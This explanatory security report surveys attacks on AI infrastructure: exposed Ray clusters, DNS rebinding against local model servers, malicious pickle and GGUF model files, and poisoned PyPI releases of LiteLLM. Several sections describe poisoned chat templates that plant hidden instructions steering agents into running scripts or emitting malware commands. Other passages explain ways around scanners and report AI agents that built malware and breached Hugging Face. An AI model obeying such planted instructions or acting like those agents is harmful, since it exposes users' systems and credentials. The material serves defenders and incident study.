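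To keep the miners hidden, the attackers often limited them to about 60% of a cluster's processors, so that legitimate jobs kept running, and gave them names resembling those of normal system processes. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle while a miner was apparently occupying 23.9 GB of their memory, because the miner ran as a separate process that Ray did not track. The malware also shut down rival groups' miners and blocked their connections.

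Infected machines fetched new instructions every 15 minutes from an account on GitLab, a site where programmers share code. GitLab removed the account on November 5, and by November 10 the attackers had moved to its competitor GitHub. When GitHub blocked them on November 17, they opened another account within two hours. Removing the accounts could only delay the campaign, because the clusters remained open.

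One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers stole credentials that gave them full control of a production database. They also used some clusters to flood other websites with traffic. One server gave access to a 240 GB archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. The theft of models is less well established than the theft of credentials. Wiz, a cloud security company, says in its summary of the campaign that the attackers took source code, models and datasets, but Lumelsky and Elbaz say only that they could have stolen such models and code.

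### Operators' responsibility or unsafe defaults?

Anyscale and Oligo also disagree about what Ray's default is. An Anyscale spokesperson told Help Net Security that Ray is not exposed if users keep its default configuration or follow its documentation (*AI framework vulnerability is being used to compromise enterprise servers (CVE-2023-48022)*, 2024). Oligo replied, in effect, that many companies start from ready-made templates, which often set the dashboard to listen on 0.0.0.0. That address covers all of a machine's network connections, whereas 127.0.0.1 (the loopback address, or localhost) accepts connections only from the machine itself. Oligo also found the 0.0.0.0 setting in Ray's official Kubernetes guide.

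Both sides may be right, because a plain installation can be closed while the setups that companies copy are open. The setting also has a legitimate purpose, since a program in a container usually has to listen beyond its own loopback address to be reachable from outside the container. A firewall can still keep strangers out if someone remembers to configure it.

Anyscale could point out that many tools are dangerous on an open network and that its documentation clearly said so. It also told TechTarget that none of its customers had reported related attacks. But those customers use Anyscale's hosted version of Ray, which already had a login, evidently because Anyscale thought its paying customers needed one. Their experience therefore supports including a login more than leaving it out.

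Oligo mainly argues that users do not behave as the documentation assumes. The industry experts it consulted had not heard of the CVE and did not know that the dashboard contained a job interface. R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign* calls security a shared responsibility and urges users to follow developers' guidance, but it also observes that AI experts are often not security experts. Guidance is unlikely to protect people who do not recognise the danger it describes. CERT/CC made a similar argument about Keras, whose developers also relied on a warning in the documentation.

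Kubeflow partly supports Anyscale's position, because Kubeflow's dashboard was closed by default and users opened it anyway. People who need to work remotely have a strong reason to open a closed network, which removes its protection. But a login still protects users after they make that mistake. Anyscale's fear that a login would make users careless is reasonable, but the victims in both ShadowRay campaigns were already careless, or unaware of the danger, without one.

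Anyscale was right that a login cannot replace isolation. Anyone who gets past the login can still run any code on the cluster, and one user's job may be able to interfere with another's. Companies that provide a platform for Ray can supply both protections. Red Hat's OpenShift AI 3.0, for instance, enforces network isolation and authenticated access for Ray clusters by default.

### How Ray gained a login

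Anyscale kept its promise two years after making it. On November 21, 2025, three days after Oligo's second report, Saglam announced a token login, which requires every machine and user to present a secret string to the cluster. The login arrived in Ray 2.52.0 on November 26, but users had to turn it on. The next day, GitHub's advisory *Ray's New Token Authentication is Disabled By Default* (2025) listed that default as a separate vulnerability. The older CVE remains disputed, although NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* now mentions the optional token login.

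The login was still optional in August 2026. Ray's documentation sets out a gradual change.

| Ray version | Token login |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | None |
| 2.52.0 (November 2025) | Available, but off by default |
| 2.59 | On by default for clusters on a single machine, with an exception |
| 2.61 | On by default for all clusters |

In version 2.59, Ray creates a token automatically when a Python script starts it on one machine. But when someone starts a cluster's main machine from the command line and no token exists, Ray prints a warning and starts without a login. Version 2.61 does not start in that case. In mid-November 2026, the documentation still described that version as a future release, so a new cluster of several machines could start without a login.

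Users can still turn off the login in version 2.61, though Ray then displays a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster can run code on it. The token never expires, everyone on the cluster shares the same one, and it travels unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption, so someone who can read the network traffic could copy it. The token would still have stopped both ShadowRay campaigns as Oligo described them, because those attackers relied on servers that required no credentials. It will not protect clusters that still run older versions.

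### When a website can reach a local server

When one of these tools runs on a laptop and listens only on the loopback address, the laptop's web browser can still reach it, and the browser runs code from every website the user visits. Developers often assume, however, that a tool set up this way needs no login.

Browsers normally prevent one website from reading another's data. But they identify a site mainly by its name, and the site's owner decides which numerical address that name leads to. In a DNS rebinding attack, the name first leads to the attacker's server, which delivers a web page. The attacker then changes the DNS record so that the name leads to 127.0.0.1, the visitor's own machine. When the page requests more data from the same name, the browser sends the request to a program on that machine.

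Doussot (2024), in *Technical Advisory*, found that in early 2024 a web page could use the local model server Ollama without authorisation and extract files. Ollama's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.1.29.

Ray had the same weakness for longer. Its developers had tried to block requests from web pages by rejecting any request whose browser label began with "Mozilla". Code on a web page can change that label in Firefox and Safari, though not in Chrome. An attacker could combine this with DNS rebinding to run commands on a developer's machine from a malicious page or advertisement, without another click. The flaw, CVE-2025-62593, affected versions before 2.52.0, the release that introduced proper checks on where a browser request comes from.

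Nearly nine months after that release, CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be exploiting. US federal agencies had from August 17 to August 20, 2026 to update Ray or stop using it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, recommended turning on the token login even for local development, because a malicious page cannot read or guess the token. In 2023, by contrast, Anyscale did not consider the missing login a bug.

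A flaw in NVIDIA's NemoClaw, made public the following week, shows how easily a setup program can remove a local server's protection. NemoClaw runs the AI agent OpenClaw inside a sandbox and can use Ollama to run the agent's model on the same computer. Because the sandbox is a container, it could not reach Ollama on the computer's loopback address. Itach and Luz (2026) found in *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* that NemoClaw therefore made Ollama listen on every network interface, but its installation message told users that Ollama was on "localhost".

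This change exposed Ollama to other devices on the same network and switched off a defence against malicious websites. Ollama has no login, but it normally rejects requests addressed to names that are not local. That stops DNS rebinding, because a rebinding request still carries the attacker's domain name. Ollama skips this check when it listens beyond the loopback address. Its other check compares the website that sent the request with the name the request is addressed to. In a rebinding attack the two match, so the request gets through.

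Itach and Luz used this access to alter the model's chat template, which formats its input. The template processes every message, including OpenClaw's system prompt (its standing instructions), so an instruction added there remained in later conversations. They had considered adding a hidden system prompt instead, but OpenClaw's own system prompt overrides any other. In their demonstration, a single visit to a web page made the agent include a marker of their choice in its answers. A real attacker could tell the agent to write insecure code or send out private files. The sandbox would reduce the harm to the computer itself, but it would not protect any code repositories or company systems that the agent had permission to use.

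NVIDIA released a fix on August 25 and gave the flaw, CVE-2026-65105, a score of 8.1. According to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026), NVIDIA's rating assumes an attacker on a nearby network and no action by the user. That fits an attack from another device in the same office better than one from a website, which requires the user to visit a page. NVIDIA lists information disclosure and denial of service as the possible effects, but not the change to the model that Itach and Luz demonstrated.

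In SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026), Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck Software says that NemoClaw now refuses, in the setups it covers, to use an Ollama server that listens beyond the loopback address. Users may struggle to tell whether they have the fix, because NVIDIA lists version 0.0.25 as both affected and repaired. Installing the fix would probably not undo an earlier attack, because the altered template is stored with the model. Users would also have to compare the template with a clean copy or download the model again.

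## 2021 onward: model files that run code when loaded

The attack on NemoClaw changed a model that was already on the victim's computer, but an attacker can also put malware in a model before publishing it. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, traces the practice of hiding malware in model files to EvilModel, a 2021 study in which researchers wrote it into the last bits of the weights, where a change barely alters each number. A separate program had to extract and start that malware. Many models don't need one because their format lets a file run code while the framework loads it.

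### Pickle as a list of instructions

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding objects, and the program that reads the file carries them out in order. Most instructions only handle values. For example, one puts a number on a stack (a temporary pile of values), and another collects the top few values into a list. But rebuilding an array or a model layer usually requires calling the function that makes such objects, so pickle also has instructions that find a function by name and call it with values from the stack.

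Suppose a PyTorch file holds a layer with two rows of three weights. The file's pickle instructions name PyTorch's function for rebuilding arrays, supply the shape and the location of the six numbers, and call the function. The ordinary pickle reader does not check which function the file names, so an attacker can name one that starts another program, which runs before the model makes any predictions. The remaining instructions can still build a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

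JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024) argues that a library needs no CVE for running code from a malicious pickle file, because the format allows this and the developers would have nothing to fix. TensorFlow's policy of treating models as programs rests on similar reasoning. Yet H2O, a machine learning platform, did receive a CVE for a comparable flaw. It stored a model's settings in Java's own object format, so importing a malicious model could run code. The difference seems to be that few users would guess that loading a list of settings can run code.

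By March 2024, JFrog had found roughly 100 models on Hugging Face that performed hidden actions when loaded, none of which Hugging Face had detected, according to *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (l33tdawg, 2024), a repost from Ars Technica. Most appeared to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users. Developers have responded with scanners that look for suspicious instructions, a restricted loader that blocks them, and a file format that contains no instructions.

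### Scanning for suspicious instructions

Hugging Face checks pickle files with Picklescan, which looks for dangerous functions without running the file. This works only if the scanner can recognize the dangerous functions and reads each file the same way as the framework. Several attackers have exploited differences in how the two read files.

In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models whose pickle instructions broke off partway through. Picklescan showed an error at the break but missed the dangerous functions before it (Help Net Security, *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*, 2025). A pickle loader executes each instruction as it reads it, so the malware would have run before the loader reached the break. The malware opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine through which an attacker can send commands.

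The two models had apparently been online for more than eight months. They may have harmed few people, because their makers had compressed them in an unusual archive format that PyTorch's normal loading function could not open. ReversingLabs, which named the technique nullifAI, thought the models looked more like a test of it than a working attack. Hugging Face removed the models and improved Picklescan's handling of broken files.

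A year later, another unusual archive format got past the scanners. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a repository from March 2026 that was presented as a language model but contained only a 10.2 KB pickle file. The file used an old PyTorch format based on TAR archives, which researchers already knew could evade scanners. After three days, it had 108 downloads, and every scanner on the site had either reported no issue or still had it queued.

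A correct warning may not stop people from loading a malicious model. In May 2026, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described weights that Hugging Face had flagged as unsafe but still let people download. Loading them in a controlled test ran commands that read sensitive files and contacted outside servers. Large files can also escape Hugging Face's virus scan, which covers only files under 2 GB, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). A model with seven billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 GB.

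Scanning is free for the user and can detect attacks that reuse a known trick. But a clean result means only that the scanner detected nothing dangerous in the parts of the file it read.

### Restricted loading

PyTorch's restricted mode, called weights_only, allows only a list of data types and functions that it needs to rebuild arrays and similar data. An attacker's function therefore fails even if nobody has seen it before. In December 2024, JFrog still described this mode as a setting that users had to turn on. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), it is the default from version 2.6, so it also protects users who don't know about pickle.

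JFrog found one of the gaps in this protection through TorchScript, PyTorch's system for saving a model as a program that can run without Python. A TorchScript model could use PyTorch's function for saving files to overwrite other files on the computer. This worked even when the user had loaded the model in restricted mode, because the write happened later, when the model received its first input. An attacker could destroy data or replace a pickle file that another program would later load without restrictions.

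The memory corruption error that OSV scores at 8.8 was in the restricted mode itself. This mode still has to interpret pickle instructions, which makes it complicated enough to contain such mistakes. Users can also turn the restriction off, for instance to load an older model that contains objects not on the list.

### Why Safetensors has nothing to execute

A safetensors file contains only the header's length, a text header and the raw numbers, with no instructions to run. The table shows how it could store a small layer with two arrays, one of 2 by 3 numbers and one of three, at four bytes per number.

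| Part | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The size of the header, in this example 150 | 8 bytes |
| Header | The name, number type, shape, start and end of each array | 150 bytes |
| Data | The first array from position 0 to 24, the second from 24 to 36 | 36 bytes |

The reader takes the header's length from the first eight bytes, reads the header, and copies the numbers after it into arrays of the stated shapes. It can check that the arrays' sizes match their positions. Here they do, since the first array needs 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 bytes and the second needs 3 × 4 = 12. The header can name an array but not a function, and the reader never calls anything the file names. If an attacker puts a program in the data, the framework treats its bytes as weights and does arithmetic with them.

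An attacker also cannot add a program after the last array. Düzgün points out that the loader rejects a file whose arrays do not fill it exactly, so the example must be 194 bytes long.

JFrog nevertheless advises against loading any untrusted model, even in Safetensors, because the library that reads it may have bugs. That is sensible in principle, but JFrog's two detailed examples do not involve Safetensors, and both concern tools that do much more than copy numbers into arrays. One is the TorchScript flaw. The other was in MLeap, a tool for deploying models, which unpacked ZIP archives without checking that every file stayed inside the intended folder.

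Safetensors covers only a model's weights. The model's repository usually contains other files, some of which can be programs.

### Code that comes with the model

A new kind of model may need layers that no standard library includes, so its makers often publish their own Python code with it. In the Transformers library, the model's configuration file can point to this code, which the library runs only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting. Once that setting is on, a safe format for the weights doesn't protect the user from malicious code, because the code can run before the library reads any weights.

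In an attack on November 24, 2026, a new Hugging Face account published a fake version of Meta's Llama model, according to ThreatRoundup's summary of a JFrog report. The model's configuration pointed to malicious custom Python code, two pickle files contained the same malware, and another component tried to break out of the program that formats conversations. The malware searched the server's settings for passwords and keys and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A company's network monitoring might easily miss this, because traffic between a model server and Hugging Face looks normal.

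PyTorch's default setting would have blocked the pickle files, and Transformers would have contained the third method, but neither would have protected a user who had agreed to run custom code. JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's test set off the malware, which published the agent's API key and database password. Five hours later, the same account posted a second model that had code but no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it, probably because it had no pickle file to scan. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

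Some attackers simply ask the user to run a script. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI release, with a nearly identical description, that included a loader script. When run on Windows, the script installed malware that steals passwords and other data. The repository topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours, though The Hacker News (2026) reports suspicions that someone had inflated these numbers. Popularity is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

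Datasets can also carry code. In July 2026, an intruder got into Hugging Face's own systems through a dataset that did, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026).

### A check at the wrong moment

On July 27, 2026, the security company Zafran published details of flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. The flaws let a repository run its own code even when trust_remote_code, the setting that allows custom code, was off.

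Hugging Face's Diffusers library loaded a model with two requests. The first fetched the configuration file, which the library checked for custom code requirements. The second fetched the rest of the repository, and the library loaded any code it found there. The check therefore missed any code that the first request did not reveal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes several ways to bypass the check.

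The simplest way was to name a file None.py. If the user had not asked for custom code, the relevant setting contained None, Python's word for no value. The library added a file ending to this and looked for None.py. The check used a different code path and did not detect the file, so a repository containing it could run code under the default settings. This flaw, CVE-2026-44827, has a score of 8.8.

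To exploit CVE-2026-45804, an attacker had to change the configuration file between the first and second requests. Zafran measured this gap at about 0.3 seconds, and the attack worked only the first time a user downloaded the model. Targeting one particular person would be difficult, but the owner of a popular repository could repeatedly change the file for a moment until a change fell within someone's gap. With 10,000 first-time downloads a day, spread evenly, one would begin about every 8.6 seconds, and about one change in 29 would succeed.

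A third CVE, also scored 8.8, covered three more variants. In one, loading a copy already on the user's disk skipped the check.

Hugging Face had fixed all three in version 0.38.0 on May 1, nearly three months before Zafran published the details. The new version performs the check when it loads the code, so it examines what it is about to run. The Hacker News reports that the flaws affect users who load custom pipelines (their own sequences of processing steps), but the None.py flaw, as Infosecurity Magazine describes it, also affected people who had not asked for one. Anyone with an older version should update. Zafran also found a similar flaw in Transformers and says Hugging Face has acknowledged it.

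The flaw was a common programming error, checking something at one moment and using it at another, and moving the check fixed it. These flaws are consistent with the view that machine learning software mainly needs the same care as other software.

### Poisoned chat templates

A chat template is also a program that comes with a model, though few users think of it as one. It formats each conversation for the model, such as by marking who wrote each message. Most templates use Jinja2, a small language that can repeat steps, test conditions and insert text. GGUF, a popular format for running language models on one's own computer, stores the template in the same file as the weights. Models in Safetensors have it in a separate file.

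Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio apply the template before every reply. They run it in a restricted engine that cannot reach the operating system, so the template cannot start malware directly. But the template can still insert an instruction that the user never sees, as in the attack on NemoClaw.

The AI security company Pillar Security described poisoned GGUF templates in July 2025. It had told Hugging Face and LM Studio about them in June, according to TechIntelPro. Pillar warned that a repository's web page could show a clean template while the downloaded file contained a different one. In 2026, Fogel and colleagues tested the attack on 18 models and four inference engines, according to Düzgün. Some of their templates did nothing until the user typed a chosen phrase, and others took over an AI agent's tool calls.

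A template like that behaves much like a model backdoor but is far easier to find, because anyone who opens it can read its conditions. Pillar Security argues that people miss these backdoors because they do not yet treat templates as security-relevant code. By its count, Hugging Face had over 180,000 quantized models in January 2026 but only around 2,600 distinct chat templates among them, so reviewing every template would be manageable.

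### Five malicious models in 3.27 million repositories

On November 26, 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Of these, 226,310 contained GGUF files, according to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026). The scan read only the beginning and end of each GGUF file and analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them. Düzgün then excluded research samples and security tests by hand, which left five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by November 27.

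One account, timdedid, had published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. If a user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction for any AI agent that could run commands, directing it to download and run a script. The attack would succeed only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run the script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

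The other account, Mir2k, had published two "uncensored" models, a common label for versions that refuse fewer requests. Each file had a Windows trojan after its last array. Programs that load GGUF files ignore anything there, whereas the Safetensors loader would have rejected the file. The trojan in the first model was followed by about half a megabyte of filler, so a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes would miss it. The trojan in the second model was compressed, which removed the patterns that antivirus programs recognise.

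The models' templates were harmless at first, but Mir2k replaced them on November 26. The new templates contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, Windows' command-line tool. Loading either model did not start the trojan, but if the user copied and ran the command, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. The trojan could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency.

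Sources disagree about the upload dates. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, which summarises a GIGAZINE article, dates the first Mir2k model to November 14 and the second to November 16. KIberblick gives November 22 and 24. The later dates are more likely, because Local Model Watch, citing Düzgün's report, says that the account did not exist until November 22. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that the account created 14 repositories that day. Twelve were empty and named after models expected soon, presumably to prepare for further attacks.

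The number of victims is even less certain. Düzgün's title refers to more than 2,400, but Düzgün notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before November 26 has the trojan without the template that triggers it, and later users still had to run the command. The download total rose from 1,502 to 2,428 in one day, mostly because of the two Mir2k models. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports 2,807 a day later.

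Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29. That day, KIberblick found a copy of a timdedid model still available from Ollama's public library. The copy had 173 downloads, and its checksum matched that of the malicious file.

Users of llama.cpp and Ollama can protect themselves by supplying a template they have checked, which replaces the one in the file. Düzgün also released a tool, gguf-radar, that detects suspicious templates and removes hidden data without changing the weights. Mir2k's templates became harmful days after publication, so a model needs to be checked again if the software later downloads a new version.

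### How developers load flagged models

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched GitHub for code that mentioned any of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged for unsafe deserialization, backdoors or dangerous operations. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in at least one project each, with 21,313 mentions across 5,040 projects.

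Some of the mentions are harmless. The most frequently mentioned model is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. The most common one outside testing classifies text as positive or negative and has over 655,000 downloads. Protect AI had flagged its pickle file for code execution, yet the model appeared in 449 projects and in 82 Spaces, Hugging Face's hosted web applications. Other people had trained 24 models from it, and only four of those had switched to Safetensors.

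Because a program can mention a model without loading it dangerously, Nguyen and colleagues examined 1,156 non-test Python files more closely. They traced how each flagged model's name reached the function that loaded it, through variables, helper functions and conditions. The conditions they found only decided which model to load or whether to download it again. No recurring pattern included a check of the model's origin or its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file changes.

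They then compared the loading code for the frameworks most relevant to each kind of flaw with the danger Protect AI had reported. Code loaded a flagged model in a relevant way in 554 places, and 553 of these met the conditions for the flaw.

| How the code loaded the model | Places |
|---|---|
| With a function that has no safe-loading setting | 272 |
| With the available safe setting left out or turned off | 261 |
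| As a Keras model, without specifying safe mode | 16 |
| As a TensorFlow model in an unsafe format | 4 |

In a further 48 places, developers had turned on trust_remote_code.

These figures probably overstate the danger on current software. Nguyen and colleagues count a PyTorch load as unsafe if the developer did not specify weights_only, but since version 2.6 PyTorch has used the restricted mode by default. Some of the 261 cases are therefore safe if the user has updated PyTorch. The researchers could not tell from the source code alone which version each user had, and they acknowledge that not every instance is exploitable. The new default does not protect code in which the developer explicitly turned a safeguard off.

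### Few malicious files, many unsafe loaders

The scan's estimate of about 1.5 malicious models per million repositories understates the rate for all kinds of malicious models combined. The scan looked for poisoned templates and hidden data in GGUF files, so it would not have found a pickle attack like those of March and May. It also covered a single day, two days after Hugging Face disabled the AI agent's 13 repositories.

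Attackers also use Hugging Face to spread malware by means other than model files. In late November 2026, JFrog found 3,501 Spaces that advertised game cheats and led visitors to password-stealing malware, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. The campaign also included at least 201 model repositories, some of them empty. Counting every harmful repository would give a much larger total than Düzgün's five, but that total would be a poor measure of the danger of loading a model.

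The count of 16,977 flagged models may overstate the danger, because most of Protect AI's flags may concern files that can run code but contain nothing harmful. The number of confirmed victims of malicious model files appears to be small so far, and someone who downloads a well-known model from its original maker has little reason to expect malware.

That could change quickly if an attacker took over a popular model, for instance with a stolen access token like those exposed in the first ShadowRay campaign. The 449 projects that mention the text classifier could then be at risk without changing their own code, if they download its latest version and load it unsafely. Specifying an exact version would keep out the replacement, and loading weights only from Safetensors would stop a new pickle file from running. Both usually take a line or two of code, so they are worth doing even while malicious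 files remain rare.

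## 2022 onward: malicious releases of AI packages

A safe file format does not help if the library that reads the file is malicious. Most AI libraries reach users as packages on PyPI, which distributes finished files without comparing them with the project's public source code. Anyone who can publish a project's releases can therefore add code that never appears on GitHub. In the known cases, attackers have used such code to steal credentials and computing power, not to backdoor models.

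Installing one library can bring in dozens of packages. Suppose a library needs five others, and each of those needs five more. The installer fetches 31 packages, and if two people can publish each one, the user depends on the security of 62 accounts. Even if an attacker had a 0.1% chance of hijacking each account in a year, the chance of at least one hijacking would be about 6%.

Many projects also have a build system, such as GitHub Actions, that tests, packages and publishes each release automatically. It usually has access to the project's publishing credentials, and it runs tools that other people wrote. Those tools do not appear in the package's list of dependencies, but an attacker who controls one may be able to publish a malicious release of the package.

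Software that depends on fewer packages is less exposed to malicious releases. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two PyPI packages, one of which was the official Python library of the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM, a program that gives developers one interface to language models from many providers, supports Mistral's models but was not affected. Its developers said that it sends requests to Mistral directly and never installs Mistral's library.

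LiteLLM itself was the target of two of the four attacks below.

| Package | How the attacker got in | What ran | Time available | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | Registered an unclaimed name on PyPI | Theft of files and keys | About five days | PyTorch's developers renamed the dependency |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Hijacked the automated build, then used an old token | Cryptocurrency miner | About 12 hours for the first version | PyPI removal after user reports |
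| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, March 2026 | Stole publishing credentials | Credential theft and a software backdoor | About two and a half hours | PyPI quarantine after user reports |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026 | Took over the project's release system | Credential theft and a software backdoor | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI | Removal from PyPI and the container registries |

### A name nobody had registered

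PyTorch's developers release daily test versions called nightly builds. In 2022, these builds needed a package called torchtriton, which contained a compiler for GPU code. The developers distributed it from their own server and had not registered the name on PyPI, which let someone else upload a package there under the same name. The command for installing a nightly build made pip, Python's standard installer, search both PyTorch's server and PyPI. Pip does not give the project's own server priority, and it installed the package from PyPI.

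This technique, called dependency confusion, requires no stolen password and no flaw in PyPI. Researcher Alex Birsan had demonstrated it in 2021 against Apple, Microsoft and other companies by publishing packages under names that the companies used internally.

The malicious torchtriton ran when a program loaded the compiler, which PyTorch did not do by default. It collected system details, private login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and sent them out through DNS lookups, which normally find a website's numerical address. PyTorch's developers told anyone who had used pip to install a nightly build on Linux between December 25 and December 30 to remove it. They renamed the dependency to pytorch-triton and put a harmless placeholder on PyPI under the old name. Stable releases of PyTorch were not affected.

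Someone claiming responsibility said that the package was security research and that they had deleted the data. Outsiders could not verify this, and a researcher could have proved the weakness without copying private keys.

### A command in a branch name

Ultralytics makes popular software for detecting objects in images. PyPI found that the attack on it came through the project's automated GitHub workflows and then its PyPI token, not through a flaw in PyPI. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook describes the method as script injection. The attacker proposed a change from a branch, a separate line of development, whose name contained a command. The build system copied the name into a script and ran the command. vLLM's parser for Qwen3-Coder had the same kind of flaw.

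The attacker used the build system to add a cryptocurrency miner to version 8.3.41. A user noticed that the package on PyPI contained code that was not in the GitHub repository. The maintainers published 8.3.42 as a replacement, but the compromised build system put the miner in that version too. Two days later, the attacker published two more malicious versions using an old PyPI token that still worked.

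### How a security scanner exposed LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an attractive target because it often holds the keys to every AI service a company uses. It had more than 95 million monthly downloads in March 2026, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*.

The March attack apparently began with Trivy, a tool from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Aqua disclosed a break-in on March 1 and replaced its credentials over several days. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), Aqua acknowledged that an attacker with a working token could have stolen the new credentials during that time. On March 19, a criminal group called TeamPCP used Aqua's systems to distribute a malicious version of Trivy.

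LiteLLM's build system ran the scanner Trivy as a safety check. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain that the build system did not specify which version of Trivy to use and ran every step in one shared environment. The passwords for publishing LiteLLM were permanent settings in that environment, so a malicious version of Trivy could read them. Dholakia and Jaff present this account as their current understanding, not as proven.

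On March 24, the attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's build system. The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. It also tried to spread to every machine in a Kubernetes cluster and installed a backdoor that could download more programs.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the two versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which blocks further downloads. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI imposed the quarantine. LiteLLM's warning also covered installations of the affected versions over a period of more than five hours, which would make little sense if they had been available for only 40 minutes.

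PyPI received the first user report after 1 hour and 19 minutes and acted 1 hour and 12 minutes later. Meanwhile, the attackers tried to suppress the public warning. According to Integrity360, they flooded the GitHub discussion with automated messages and used hijacked maintainer accounts to close it as "not planned".

### Code that runs whenever Python starts

The two March versions started their malware differently. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that the malicious code in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy, its server component. Version 1.82.8 also contained a startup file that ran even if nobody used LiteLLM.

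Before Python runs a user's program, it checks the site-packages folder, where installers put libraries, for files with names ending in .pth. These files usually list other folders that contain libraries, but Python runs any line beginning with the word "import" as code. Some legitimate development tools rely on this. Administrators can also put startup settings in a module called sitecustomize, which Python runs if it exists.

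A package can therefore install a startup file beside its own code, and Python will run that file whenever it starts in the same environment. Suppose a company installs a malicious release of LiteLLM for an experiment and forgets about it. If a Python script in that environment backs up the company's database every night, the malware will run each time and can read the database password that the script uses.

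Pip is also a Python program, so using it to inspect or remove the package would start the malware again. After the October attack, LiteLLM advised users to delete the malicious files with ordinary system commands before running pip, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*.

The startup file also exposed the March attack. The malware started a second copy of Python to do its work, but that copy read the startup file too and started another, until the machine ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* recounts how Callum McMahon of FutureSearch traced a computer freeze to the package and published the finding. Users might have taken much longer to notice if the attackers had avoided this mistake or released only version 1.82.7.

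### The release system that signed malware

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. It moved releases to a private repository, replaced its permanent PyPI password with short-lived credentials and began signing its container images. Only one account, tied to a specific office laptop, could publish a release. The new system still built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0 on October 21.

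LiteLLM's first explanation of the attack was partly wrong. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), LiteLLM believed on the day of the attack that the attacker had found GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal server, where the coding assistant Claude Code had sometimes put them. Two days later, LiteLLM published a full analysis that replaced this account.

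The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, which summarises the analysis, reports that someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an experimental platform for AI agents on May 27. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but the master key was not revoked. The platform used an organisation owner's GitHub token, although it only needed permission to propose code changes. On October 10, the attacker used the master key to get into the platform and take the token.

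The owner's token gave the attacker control over all of LiteLLM's repositories. The attacker changed automated workflows to reveal their secrets and obtained two engineers' tokens. LiteLLM happened to have relaxed its release rule earlier that week, so any two engineers could start and approve a release without the office laptop. It had made the change "to accommodate the temporary push for more frequent releases", according to its analysis, quoted in TechTrenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*.

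On October 21, the attacker switched off the rule that protected the release code from unauthorised changes. The attacker then made the release system take LiteLLM's source code from Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm, which has no hyphen. One stolen account started the release, another approved it and a third deleted the records.

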